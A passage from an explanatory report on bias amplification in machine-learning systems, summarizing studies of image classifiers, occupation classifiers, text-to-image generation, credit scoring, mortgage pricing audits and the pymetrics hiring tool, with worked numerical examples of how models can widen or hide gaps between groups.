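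On the clothing pictures, the models did not amplify bias when ε was 0, because there was none to amplify, or when ε was ½, because the bias was already at its maximum. Between those values, they consistently amplified the bias, and the amplification generally grew with the bias until the bias was close to its maximum. A harder set of pictures gave a similar curve, except that the models slightly reduced the bias when it was at its maximum. Hall and colleagues suggest this happened because the models sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted.

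Amplification was lowest at a middle level of model capacity, meaning a model's ability to fit complicated patterns, and rose at lower and higher capacities. Hall and colleagues varied capacity by changing the number of layers, their width, and the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. They think the smallest models relied on inversion because they couldn't learn much else, while the largest could learn both signals and used inversion to become more confident. The penalty that gave the best accuracy was weaker than the one that gave the least amplification, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may end up with more bias than necessary.

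Amplification was also strongest early in training, when the models had learned to spot inversion but not yet the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to detect inversion and the object defined the group, the models reduced the bias early in training. In another experiment, they blended two pictures into one, with one picture determining the group and the other the right answer. The models reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when that picture was much more visible than the other.

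Accuracy rose steadily with the number of training pictures, but bias amplification was lower with very small and very large training sets than with medium ones. The researchers suspect that models trained on very few pictures never learned the biased pattern, so they couldn't amplify it.

These experiments involved only pictures, two groups and yes-or-no answers, so the numbers don't apply to loans or job applications, but the mechanism may well apply. A résumé often reveals an applicant's sex quite clearly, while future job performance is hard to predict from any résumé. Hall and colleagues found amplification under this combination of conditions. To check for it, an employer would have to build a model that predicts applicants' sex, which many developers would rather avoid.

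### Weak evidence and weak features

Leino and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a model predicts the more common outcome too often. They define amplification as the share of cases the model predicts will have an outcome, minus the share that actually have it. This overprediction can produce a gap between groups, although the measure itself doesn't compare them.

They show that some of this excess is unavoidable. Suppose 75% of applicants succeed, and the features separate successes from failures only weakly, with the two averages half a standard deviation apart. For bell-shaped data, their formula implies that the most accurate rule predicts success for almost 99% of applicants. Now suppose the success rate is 75% in one group and 25% in another, and a model that receives group membership applies the most accurate rule to each. It will accept about 99% of the first group and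 1% of the second, widening the gap from 50 points to about 98. Any correction would make the predictions less accurate.

Leino and colleagues also identify a kind of amplification that developers can remove. Many features are weak, meaning that each is only slightly predictive of the outcome. When training data are limited, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model step by step, tends to give these features too much weight. If more of them point towards one outcome than the other, the errors add up. In one simulation, the two outcomes were equally common, and the data had one strong feature for each outcome and 1,000 weak features, nearly all of which pointed the same way. The model predicted one of the outcomes about 74% of the time.

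Removing the weak features often reduced the excess. On a prostate cancer data set, the excess fell from 47 points to 10, and accuracy rose from 53% to 90%. In a model that rated photographs of celebrities as attractive or not, the excess fell from 7.7 points to 0.2 with no loss of accuracy. But on a colon cancer data set, it fell only from 23.1 points to 22.6.

Text-based hiring tools are an obvious place to look for this problem, because they may use thousands of words that each reveal very little. If many of those words are also slightly more common among men, giving those words too much weight would favor men, though Leino and colleagues didn't test this.

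### One model for everyone

A bank can train one model for all its customers or a separate model for each group. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use this choice as their baseline. For them, bias is the difference between the groups in a model's average error on new cases, and they define

amplification = (difference in error with one shared model) ÷ (difference in error with separate models)

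A result above 1 means that sharing a model makes the difference larger. In the earlier example of recent movers, for instance, nearly all of the shared model's error fell on group B, while separate models with enough data would predict both groups' repayment rates correctly.

Subramonian and colleagues found that a shared model can amplify bias even when the groups are the same size, if the features relate to the outcome differently in each group. They worked out the expected errors for a simplified class of models and checked them in simulations. Amplification was especially strong in large models when the number of features was close to the number of training records. In one set of simulations, models with more adjustable parameters than training records generally amplified bias, and did so more as training went on, while smaller models generally reduced it. Using a shared model made little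 difference with very strong regularization or very short training.

This may not contradict the V-shape, in which the smallest models also amplified bias, because the two studies measured amplification differently. Hall and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the labels, while Subramonian and colleagues compared errors under two ways of training.

Sharing a model can also help the group with worse data. In one experiment, researchers colored handwritten digits red or green at random and gave wrong training labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Separate models for each color did much worse on green digits than on red ones. A shared model did about equally well on both because red and green digits have the same shapes, so what it learned from the cleaner red examples also applied to the green ones. The theory covers only linear models and roughly bell-shaped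 data, so it is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating the size of the effect in a real bank.

### Surgeons who are women

The best-known demonstration related to hiring is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that named the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. Recruiters might use such a tool to search the web for candidates.

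Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, which used only the words that appeared in a biography, recognized 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. The effect on women's share follows from

women ÷ men among those recognized = (women ÷ men in the occupation) × (share of women recognized ÷ share of men recognized)

For surgeons, the ratio of women to men among those the classifier recognized was 0.171 × 0.768, or about 0.131, so women were only 11.6% of them. Across occupations, the smaller women's share was, the worse the classifier did at recognizing them compared with men, with a correlation of 0.85. In occupations where men were scarce, it was worse at recognizing men than women.

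The threshold mechanism is probably at work here too. The classifier has to assign one occupation, so when a biography would suit either a physician or a surgeon, the word "she" can shift the prediction to the occupation with more women. To test the influence of such words, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she". The simplest classifier changed its prediction for 5.5% of the biographies. Of the female rappers it classified correctly only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% as "model".

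Deleting names and gendered words narrowed the gaps without making the classifiers noticeably less accurate. The correlation fell only to 0.74, partly because the remaining text still revealed a person's sex about two-thirds of the time. In a simulation where the people the classifiers recognized in one round became the candidates for the next, the minority sex's share shrank further.

The study is about recognizing what people already do, which is easier than judging how well they would do it. The 11.6% also excludes people the classifier wrongly labelled as surgeons, though a recruiter would see them in the search results too.

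### Comparing like with like

Amplification can also appear where there is little or none, if the training examples differ from the cases on which researchers test the model. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found this in Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. They had it draw people in 62 occupations, 500 times for each of four prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then compared the share of women with the share in training pictures whose captions named the same occupation:

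amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those the program drew, so the program amplified the bias by 15 percentage points.

However, the prompts didn't mention gender, while about 60% of the training captions did, often because the person's gender was unusual for the occupation. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Among the engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations, making the captions and prompts more similar each time.

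| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.7 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.8 |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 |

The last figure is low partly because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. For the captions that didn't, about 2 points of amplification remained, so most of the original 12.6 points came from the way the comparison was made. This means the program was mostly copying the pictures whose captions resembled the prompt, though someone who types "engineer" could still get nine men for every woman.

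*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies typically find stronger biases in language models than in their training data or in the people who wrote it. How well each study supports this depends partly on whether its training text and test questions were comparable. The same problem arises when a bank compares this year's decisions with labels from a different mix of applicants.

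*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because its training and test cases came from the same pool. The researchers trained a language model to grade short written answers from California's eighth-grade science test. Human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, and the model learned from about 1,400 answers to each of five questions. Top-scoring answers from students still learning English made up less than 1% of all answers.

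Human raters gave English learners top marks less often than other students, and the model widened this gap on all five questions, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The gap grew by 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size. The increases were statistically significant over ten training runs for each question, which is good evidence that the model modestly amplified the gap in the human ratings.

Wang and colleagues attribute the amplification to a shortage of top-scoring answers from English learners, which would lead the model to associate good answers with the way other students write. Their data only partly support this. When they added 20 more real top-scoring answers from English learners to the training data, average amplification fell on three questions, barely changed on the fourth and rose slightly on the fifth. They had also deliberately worsened the shortage by training on only 1%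 of the available training answers. They also treat the human scores as correct. If the raters had marked English learners down for their language, the model's gap would exceed the true difference in scientific knowledge by more than 1.2 points.

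## What does the evidence from credit scoring show?

Lenders keep records of who repaid, so researchers can check a credit model against actual repayment as well as other lenders' decisions. The results can look contradictory. Black Americans have much lower credit scores than white Americans on average, yet they fall behind on payments more often than white Americans with the same score. A more flexible model helped minority borrowers in one study but left them further behind in another. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. All of this evidence concerns models that calculate risk from financial records, not language models that read applications.

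### Replacing an old model with a new one

The traditional way to predict default is logistic regression, a formula that adds up a contribution from each feature. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can also learn curved relationships and the effects of combinations of features. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) asked who would gain if mortgage lenders switched from logistic regression to a random forest. They calculated borrowers' predicted risk with each method, using data on about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. The random forest predicted a lower risk than logistic regression for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, but for only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

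Fuster and colleagues found that most of the effect came from the flexible model's ability to fit the relationship between features and default more closely. Triangulation, their term for inferring people's race from their other features, explained little of it. An invented example with 120 borrowers shows how a closer fit can widen a gap.

| Income | Borrowers in group A | Borrowers in group B | Actual default rate | Straight-line model | Flexible model |
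|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 30 | 20% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Middle | 30 | 10 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| High | 20 | 20 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |

The straight-line model must lower the predicted risk by the same amount for each step up in income. The flexible model gets the default rate right at all three income levels. Switching to it lowers the predicted risk only for middle earners, who make up half of group A but a sixth of group B. Group A's average predicted risk falls from 8.75% to 7.5%, while group B's rises from 11.25% to 12.5%, so the gap doubles from 2.5 points to 5. Race plays no part in this, because people with the same income default at the same rate in both groups.

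The new model amplifies the gap between the groups compared with the old model, which understated it. The new model exactly copies the gap in actual defaults. Fuster and colleagues used the old model as their baseline, so their result doesn't show that machine learning exaggerates anyone's risk. They also found that the new model benefited disadvantaged groups, some of whose members could get a mortgage for the first time.

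Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reached a more optimistic result with a different baseline. They compared a machine learning model of consumer default with a widely used credit score and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and it improved these groups' standing. They attribute this to the model's better performance with low-quality data. Both studies can be right, because Fuster and colleagues changed the statistical method and looked at people who had obtained mortgages, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy tested a commercial product used across consumer credit.

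### Prices when the lender bears no risk

Interest rates are hard to compare across groups because riskier borrowers normally pay more. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoided this problem by studying mortgages bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that guarantee lenders against default on the loans they buy. The companies set their fee using a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the property's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid are equally risky to the lender, even if one is more likely to default.

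Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, particularly in neighborhoods with many minority residents. The same was true of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Bartlett and colleagues put the total cost at more than $450 million a year. However, borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, to get a lower rate. If white borrowers do so more often, these fees explain part of the difference in rates.

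On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, price disparities at online financial technology ("fintech") lenders were about as large as at traditional lenders. On FHA loans, the disparities were smaller at fintech lenders in 2009–2015, and again for refinancing in 2018–2019. Moving the decision online didn't remove the gap in prices, but these results show no sign that it made the gap larger.

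Lenders can rank differently on racial gaps in approvals than on racial gaps in prices. *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) summarizes a study by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang that compared five types of mortgage lender using data from 2018 to 2023. Large banks charged minority borrowers about the same as others, or slightly less, but denied Black and Hispanic applicants much more often than white ones. Fintech lenders had narrower gaps in denials but higher rates and fees overall. Credit unions had the lowest rates but the largest extra charge for minority borrowers after adjusting for risk. Data on a bank's interest rates include only the applicants it approves, which makes it easier for a strict lender to look fair on price.

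### Thin files

A credit score can be right about a group on average and still predict poorly for individuals in it. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to property records and to marketing data about their backgrounds. They checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a common credit score, predicted default among people who had applied for a mortgage. Measured by AUC, the score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones.

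Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether they repaid other debts, such as car loans. They first checked that, among people who did get a mortgage, defaults on these other debts closely tracked mortgage defaults.

The lower accuracy could come from the model or from the data. A model that isn't allowed to know race, for instance, may fit minority borrowers badly, and a better model would then solve the problem. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training separate models for each group and by giving the groups different weights in training. Neither made much difference to the accuracy gap, even when they used machine learning with hundreds of features. Separate models worked in the earlier example of recent movers because the records contained the information needed for group B, which a thin file lacks.

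About half of the accuracy gap came from what was in applicants' credit files. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few loans, a short credit history, past defaults, or only one kind of account. With a file like that, one missed payment from years ago can lower the score disproportionately, according to an article about the study by Stanford HAI, a research institute. The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no recorded defaults. It may come from differences in what creditors report, or default may be harder to predict in some groups.

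The two economists built a model of a mortgage lender to measure the harm the noise does. They estimated how much lenders learn from screening applicants by using exams under the Community Reinvestment Act, in which regulators check whether banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an exam, so they approve some applicants they would otherwise have narrowly refused. The screening is informative if these marginal borrowers default far more often than the average borrower, and useless if they default at the same rate.

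By this estimate, the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as the noise in other applicants' scores. Phelps's formula for statistical discrimination gives an idea of the effect. Suppose true creditworthiness varies equally in both groups, and that for the majority the noise is half as large as this variation. The weight on an applicant's own score is then

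w = 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8

With 2.2 times as much noise, w is 1 / (1 + 1.1²), or about 0.45. These weights are close to the 0.8 and 0.4 in the earlier hiring example, where applicants from the second group were rejected even with a perfect score. In this way, noise hurts the strongest members of a group and makes the weakest look better than they are.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would shrink the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been wrongly rejected, given their true risk. The estimate comes from a simulation that holds the rest of the market fixed and leaves out interest rates, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Their finding that new algorithms can't fix the problem is better supported, because they tried several.

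### Why default rates mislead

A difference in default rates between Black and white borrowers at the same bank does not show that the bank held them to different standards, as Coots and colleagues explain in their 2025 audit, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. A lending standard determines the riskiest applicant a bank will accept, while a default rate is an average over everyone accepted. Black borrowers could therefore default less often than white borrowers even if the bank set the same bar for both groups, or more often even if it did not favor them. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

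Suppose a lender knows each applicant's exact risk of default and lends to anyone whose risk is below 10%. In group A, half of the borrowers have a risk of 2% and the other half 8%, so 5% of them default. In group B, a fifth have a risk of 2% and the rest 8%, so 6.8% default. The lender used the same rule for everybody, but the higher default rate in group B makes it seem lenient with that group.

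Equal default rates can also hide a double standard. Suppose a lender accepts three applicants from group A with a 2% risk of default for every one with an 8% risk, so their average risk is 3.5%. From group B, it accepts applicants with a 3.5% risk but refuses those with an 8% risk. Borrowers from both groups default at a rate of 3.5%, even though the lender refused applicants from group B who were no riskier than some it accepted from group A.

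Coots and colleagues therefore looked at profits, an approach that goes back to Becker. Interest rates are supposed to rise with risk, so a lender that prices accurately should earn about the same from every group. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, recovers nothing when a borrower defaults, and wants to earn 8% on average. It can earn that from both a borrower with a 4% risk of default and one with a 10% risk by charging the first 12.5% interest (0.96 × 1.125 = 1.08) and the second 20% (0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08).

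Now suppose the lender believes a group's risk is 10% and charges 20% interest. If the true risk is 12%, it earns 0.88 × 1.20 − 1, or 5.6%. If the true risk is 8%, it earns 10.4%. A higher return on a group's loans is therefore a sign that the lender charged that group more relative to its risk.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

Coots and colleagues applied the test to a large US fintech platform that makes unsecured personal loans, using software to approve and price them without human involvement. The main data covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and included each borrower's monthly payments. The platform supplied estimates of race based on people's names and addresses, and of gender based on first names. The return in the table is the internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the discounted repayments add up to the amount lent. APR is the annual percentage rate that borrowers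 pay.

| Borrowers | Average APR | Default rate | Lender's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers paid more than white borrowers, but not enough to offset the higher losses on their loans. Men and women paid almost the same, although men defaulted more often. By the profit test, the platform's prices favored Black borrowers over other racial groups, and men over women.

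The researchers checked whether caution about risk could explain the pattern. A cautious lender may want a higher return on riskier loans, in which case equal returns are the wrong standard. This platform did set higher return targets for riskier borrowers, but its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so caution should have raised the returns on their loans. The researchers also tested whether Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and took only the good offers. They estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested, and the pattern stayed the same.

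Charging more to people who are willing to pay more could also produce unequal profits. Coots and colleagues don't treat this as an innocent explanation, because US courts have accepted only creditworthiness, not "market forces", as a justification for disparities in loan terms.

That left errors in the risk estimates. The platform kept its risk score secret but shared all the features behind it, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same features. Its predictions matched actual default rates for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers but noticeably underestimated the risk for Black borrowers. It was accurate for men and slightly overestimated the risk for women. The platform's own prices showed the same pattern. Among people paying the same APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

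An aware model, which also received the estimates of race and gender, was accurate for every group. Using it would lower approval rates by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and raise them by about 1.5 points for women and 1 point for the other racial groups. The average APR would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. US law prohibits lenders from doing this, so the figures are only an illustration. Adding race and gender barely improved the overall ranking of borrowers, with an AUC of 0.667 compared with 0.665 for the blind model, so a lender that checked only AUC would have missed the blind model's miscalibration.

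It isn't clear why the blind model went wrong. Coots and colleagues suggest that the permitted features leave out something relevant, such as whether a borrower has relatives who can help in a bad month. The model was wrong even about people who had received loans, so this isn't the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described, in which a model learns from accepted borrowers and then misjudges the wider pool of applicants. Liu and Liang's study of subprime borrowers (people with weak credit) gives some support to the result for women. According to Bennett, women's credit scores were 6 to 8 points lower than those of men with similar credit records, though women defaulted no more often than men with the same score.

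The audit covers loan prices but not approvals. If the platform had refused Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, the profit test would not have detected the refusals. The audit also covers a single lender, and borrowers repaid most of these loans during the pandemic, so other lenders or years might show different gaps.

The estimates of race are another weakness. They put some people in the wrong group, which probably makes the gaps look smaller than they are. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, by Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, found that inferring race from surname and address made racial gaps in small-business loan approval rates look 43% smaller.

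### The same score, different repayment

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked the credit records of more than 25 million people to census and tax data, so they didn't have to infer race. In 2020 the average VantageScore 4.0 was 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people. The median score for Black people was too low for a conventional mortgage.

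They then looked at people aged 35 to 42 with a score of exactly 650. Over the next four years, 61% of the Black people fell at least 90 days behind on some debt or bill, compared with 47% of the white people and 39% of the Asian people. The figure was also higher for people whose parents had been in the poorest fifth (54%) than for those whose parents had been in the richest fifth (43%). So the score, which doesn't use race or income, understated the differences between groups. Coots and colleagues found an error in the same direction for Black borrowers.

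In 2022, VantageScore's developer published an analysis that used ZIP codes to stand in for race and found no racial bias of this kind. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced the disagreement with their own findings mainly to the ZIP codes. However, they note that a later version of Blattner and Nelson's study found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants, who are a more select group than the whole population.

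Bakker and colleagues found that differences in income explain only about 15% of the gap in repayment between Black and white people, and income and wealth together explain at most about a third, so adding income to a credit score would leave most of the gap unexplained. Where people grew up seems to matter more. From data on families who moved, they estimate that it causes at least half of the differences in repayment between hometowns, and they have suggestive evidence that it also causes part of the racial gap. Many of the missed payments were on phone and utility bills. A calibration test compares scores with missed payments, whatever caused them, so it can't show whether the circumstances behind them were fair.

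### How a group can be overrated and still lose out

A credit score can overestimate how likely Black borrowers are to repay even while lenders approve far fewer of them. Both happen when a model captures part of a real difference between groups but not all of it. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and the bank's race-blind model uses only whether an applicant's file shows a late payment.

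| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a clean file | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, would repay | 76 (95%) | 36 (90%) |
| Applicants with a late payment | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, would repay | 16 (80%) | 45 (75%) |
| Model's score for a clean file | 93% | 93% |
| Model's score for a late payment | 76% | 76% |
| Share accepted, with a threshold of 86% | 80% | 40% |
| Share accepted among those who would repay | 83% | 44% |

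The model overestimates how likely applicants in group B are to repay, whatever is in their credit files. It gives applicants with a clean file in either group a 93% chance of repaying, but 90% of those in group B repay, compared with 95% in group A. This is the calibration error in favor of group B. The bank still accepts applicants in group B at half the rate of those in group A, because more applicants in group B have a late payment on file.

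The last row, which matters most to applicants, shows that the bank turns away 45 of the 81 Bs who would repay, or more than half, compared with 16 of the 92 As who would. Bakker and colleagues found something similar in real credit scores. Gaps between groups remained after they accounted for people's later repayment, so even Black borrowers who go on to pay every bill on time tend to start with lower scores.

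Correcting the calibration wouldn't help these applicants. An aware model would lower the score to 90% for Bs with a clean file and to 75% for Bs with a late payment. The bank would make the same decisions as before, and if it priced loans by risk, the accepted Bs would pay more. Better information, the remedy that Blattner and Nelson's results point to, might help if it could separate the 45 who would repay from the 15 who wouldn't. A group's scores can be both too noisy and too generous because noise concerns how well a score tells the group's members apart, while calibration concerns whether it is right about them on average.

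Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) point out in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* that some of them are mathematically incompatible. If two groups repay at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no formula can produce scores that are calibrated for both groups and also wrong equally often about both.

### Testing whether a gap is more than chance

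Hurlin and colleagues wanted to replace rules of thumb such as the four-fifths rule with a statistical test. The test assumes that a model is fair by some chosen definition, then calculates how likely the observed gap would be if that were true. One definition requires a model to rate equal shares of men and women as good risks. Another requires this only among people in the same risk class, with similar incomes, jobs and credit histories.

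Suppose a model approves 74% of 1,000 men and 70% of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.95, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But a gap this large would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time, so the model fails a significance test at the 5% level. With the same approval rates but only 200 men and 200 women, the model would pass that test, so a pass may just mean that the sample was small.

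The three researchers tried their test on a database of retail borrowers. Models given gender as a feature failed. Once the researchers removed gender, most models passed by every definition they used, but a few highly flexible machine learning models still failed. The results also depended strongly on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as how many times a decision tree may split the data. Two banks with the same data and method could therefore get different test results because of a technical choice that neither connected with gender.

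Their method also identifies which features cause a failure. Giving every applicant the same value for one such feature sometimes let a model pass, with little loss of accuracy. Some of these features were closely related to gender or default, but others were only weakly related to either, so a lender that screened for obvious proxies could miss them.

A lending model that passes a fairness test on approvals may still be inaccurate about some groups. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited charged men and women nearly identical rates, but repayment data showed that this pricing was less even-handed than it looked.

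### Loan officers and automated systems

A bank deciding whether to automate needs to compare the software with the people whose judgment it would replace. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential data on mortgage applications that includes both the lender's decision and the recommendation of an automated underwriting system, which has no information about race. These systems recommended approval less often for minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means or the property's value.

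Risk factors in the data explained most of the racial gap in the lenders' own denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. The remaining gap could come from discrimination by staff or from something in the files that the researchers couldn't see. The automated recommendations helped them tell the two apart. If race-blind software also rejects minority applicants more often than the known risk factors would predict, it must be responding to something else in the application. Bhutta and colleagues found that such unseen factors account for at least part of the remaining gap, and they conclude that unequal treatment has played a smaller role in recent denials than earlier research suggested.

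Their data included credit scores and other information that the Chicago mortgage audit by Rathod and colleagues lacked, so they can judge much better whether lenders treat similar applicants alike. But they compare applicants with the same risk factors without questioning the factors themselves. If a sparse credit history makes a good borrower's score too low, a lender that follows the score adds no discrimination by this measure, but the borrower still doesn't get the house. The software doesn't use race, but it may still respond to factors that aren't justified, as the Massachusetts case over colleges' default rates illustrates.

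Where staff have more discretion, automation may make a larger difference. Hurlin and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Butler and coauthors looked at people who applied for a car loan and asked for a higher credit card limit in the same year. The study found strong racial discrimination in car loans, which involve dealing with a person, and none in card limits, which tend to be set automatically. The same people made both requests, so differences between applicants can't easily explain the contrast, but differences between the products might, since a car loan often involves a dealer with a financial interest in the terms.

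## What does the evidence from deployed hiring systems show?

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool provides little evidence of how hiring software affects real applicants. Better evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that uses online games to screen applicants for large employers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed the company's recommendations on 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The jobs ranged from warehouse labor to financial analysis. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the research.

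### Hiring people who resemble the staff

Applicants assessed by pymetrics play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 employees who currently do the job from those of random profiles in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications are not recommended. Employers are unlikely to look at those further, because a typical position attracts more than 2,000 applications.

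The label is therefore "works here now", not "does the job well". If training gives the two sets equal weight, the ideal score for a particular style of play is

score = s / (s + r)

where s is the share of the staff who play that way and r is the share of the random profiles who do. Suppose 60% of a bank's analysts play cautiously, compared with 40% of the random profiles. A cautious applicant scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6 and gets a recommendation, while a bold one scores 0.4 and doesn't. The bank already employs plenty of bold analysts, but the threshold turns a 60% tendency into a rule that excludes every bold applicant. If 70% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B play cautiously, group B's impact ratio is 50/70, or about 0.71.

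Cautious people may make better analysts, or the manager who hired the current analysts may have liked cautious people. The model would be the same in either case. It can also pass on discrimination in how the employer chose its staff, but only if the staff play differently from the people the employer turned away. Fifty employees is a small sample. Even if exactly half of all good analysts were cautious, a random 50 of them could plausibly include as few as 18 cautious ones or as many as 32.

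Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds. In a study it funded, researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. The gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found therefore remained after this adjustment.

### One position at a time

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.525/0.583, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result. But the federal guidelines are meant for judging one employer's selection for one job, so Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately.

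| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a correction designed to keep these to about 5% of the positions flagged. Without it, 136 positions would have failed for Black applicants. Sex made much less difference than race, with adverse impact against women in 1.75% of positions and against men in 0.1%.

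In those 82 failing positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants at a rate that was, on average, 29 percentage points lower than the rate for the most favored group. If the rates had been equal to the most favored group's, pymetrics would have recommended Black applicants in another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications. The corresponding gap for Asian applicants was 25 points.

About a tenth of the positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications because some positions attract far more applicants than others. The significance test probably adds to this difference, because some positions with few applicants may have had equally large gaps without the test detecting them.

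### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains the difference between the two results with an example. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average. A gap can also disappear from the average when no position favors Black applicants, as these invented figures show.

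| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 260 of 500 (52%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 1.04 |

Black applicants have a slightly higher recommendation rate overall only because most of them applied for warehouse work, where the tool recommends a larger share of applicants of either race. The higher overall rate does not help the 100 Black applicants who applied for finance jobs.

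Less drastic pooling can also hide gaps. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped the pymetrics positions into broad occupations, the ratios for Black and Asian applicants were above 0.8 in every occupation except architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Barcelona's public employment agency had a similar disparity between men and women. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 records of candidates considered for vacancies between 2017 and 2022, when the agency used a commercial platform to search for and shortlist candidates. Men and women had nearly identical results overall, but in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs, women's ratio was 0.786. Agency staff and employers made some of the decisions, so the software may not have caused the whole gap. The overall gender gap in shortlisting also shrank over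 the period, from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3.

### What the pymetrics data leave out

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not report their race. The study therefore probably undercounts the affected applications, and some positions had too few applicants of known race to test. Applicants who reported their race may also differ from those who didn't, which could make the measured ratios too high or too low.

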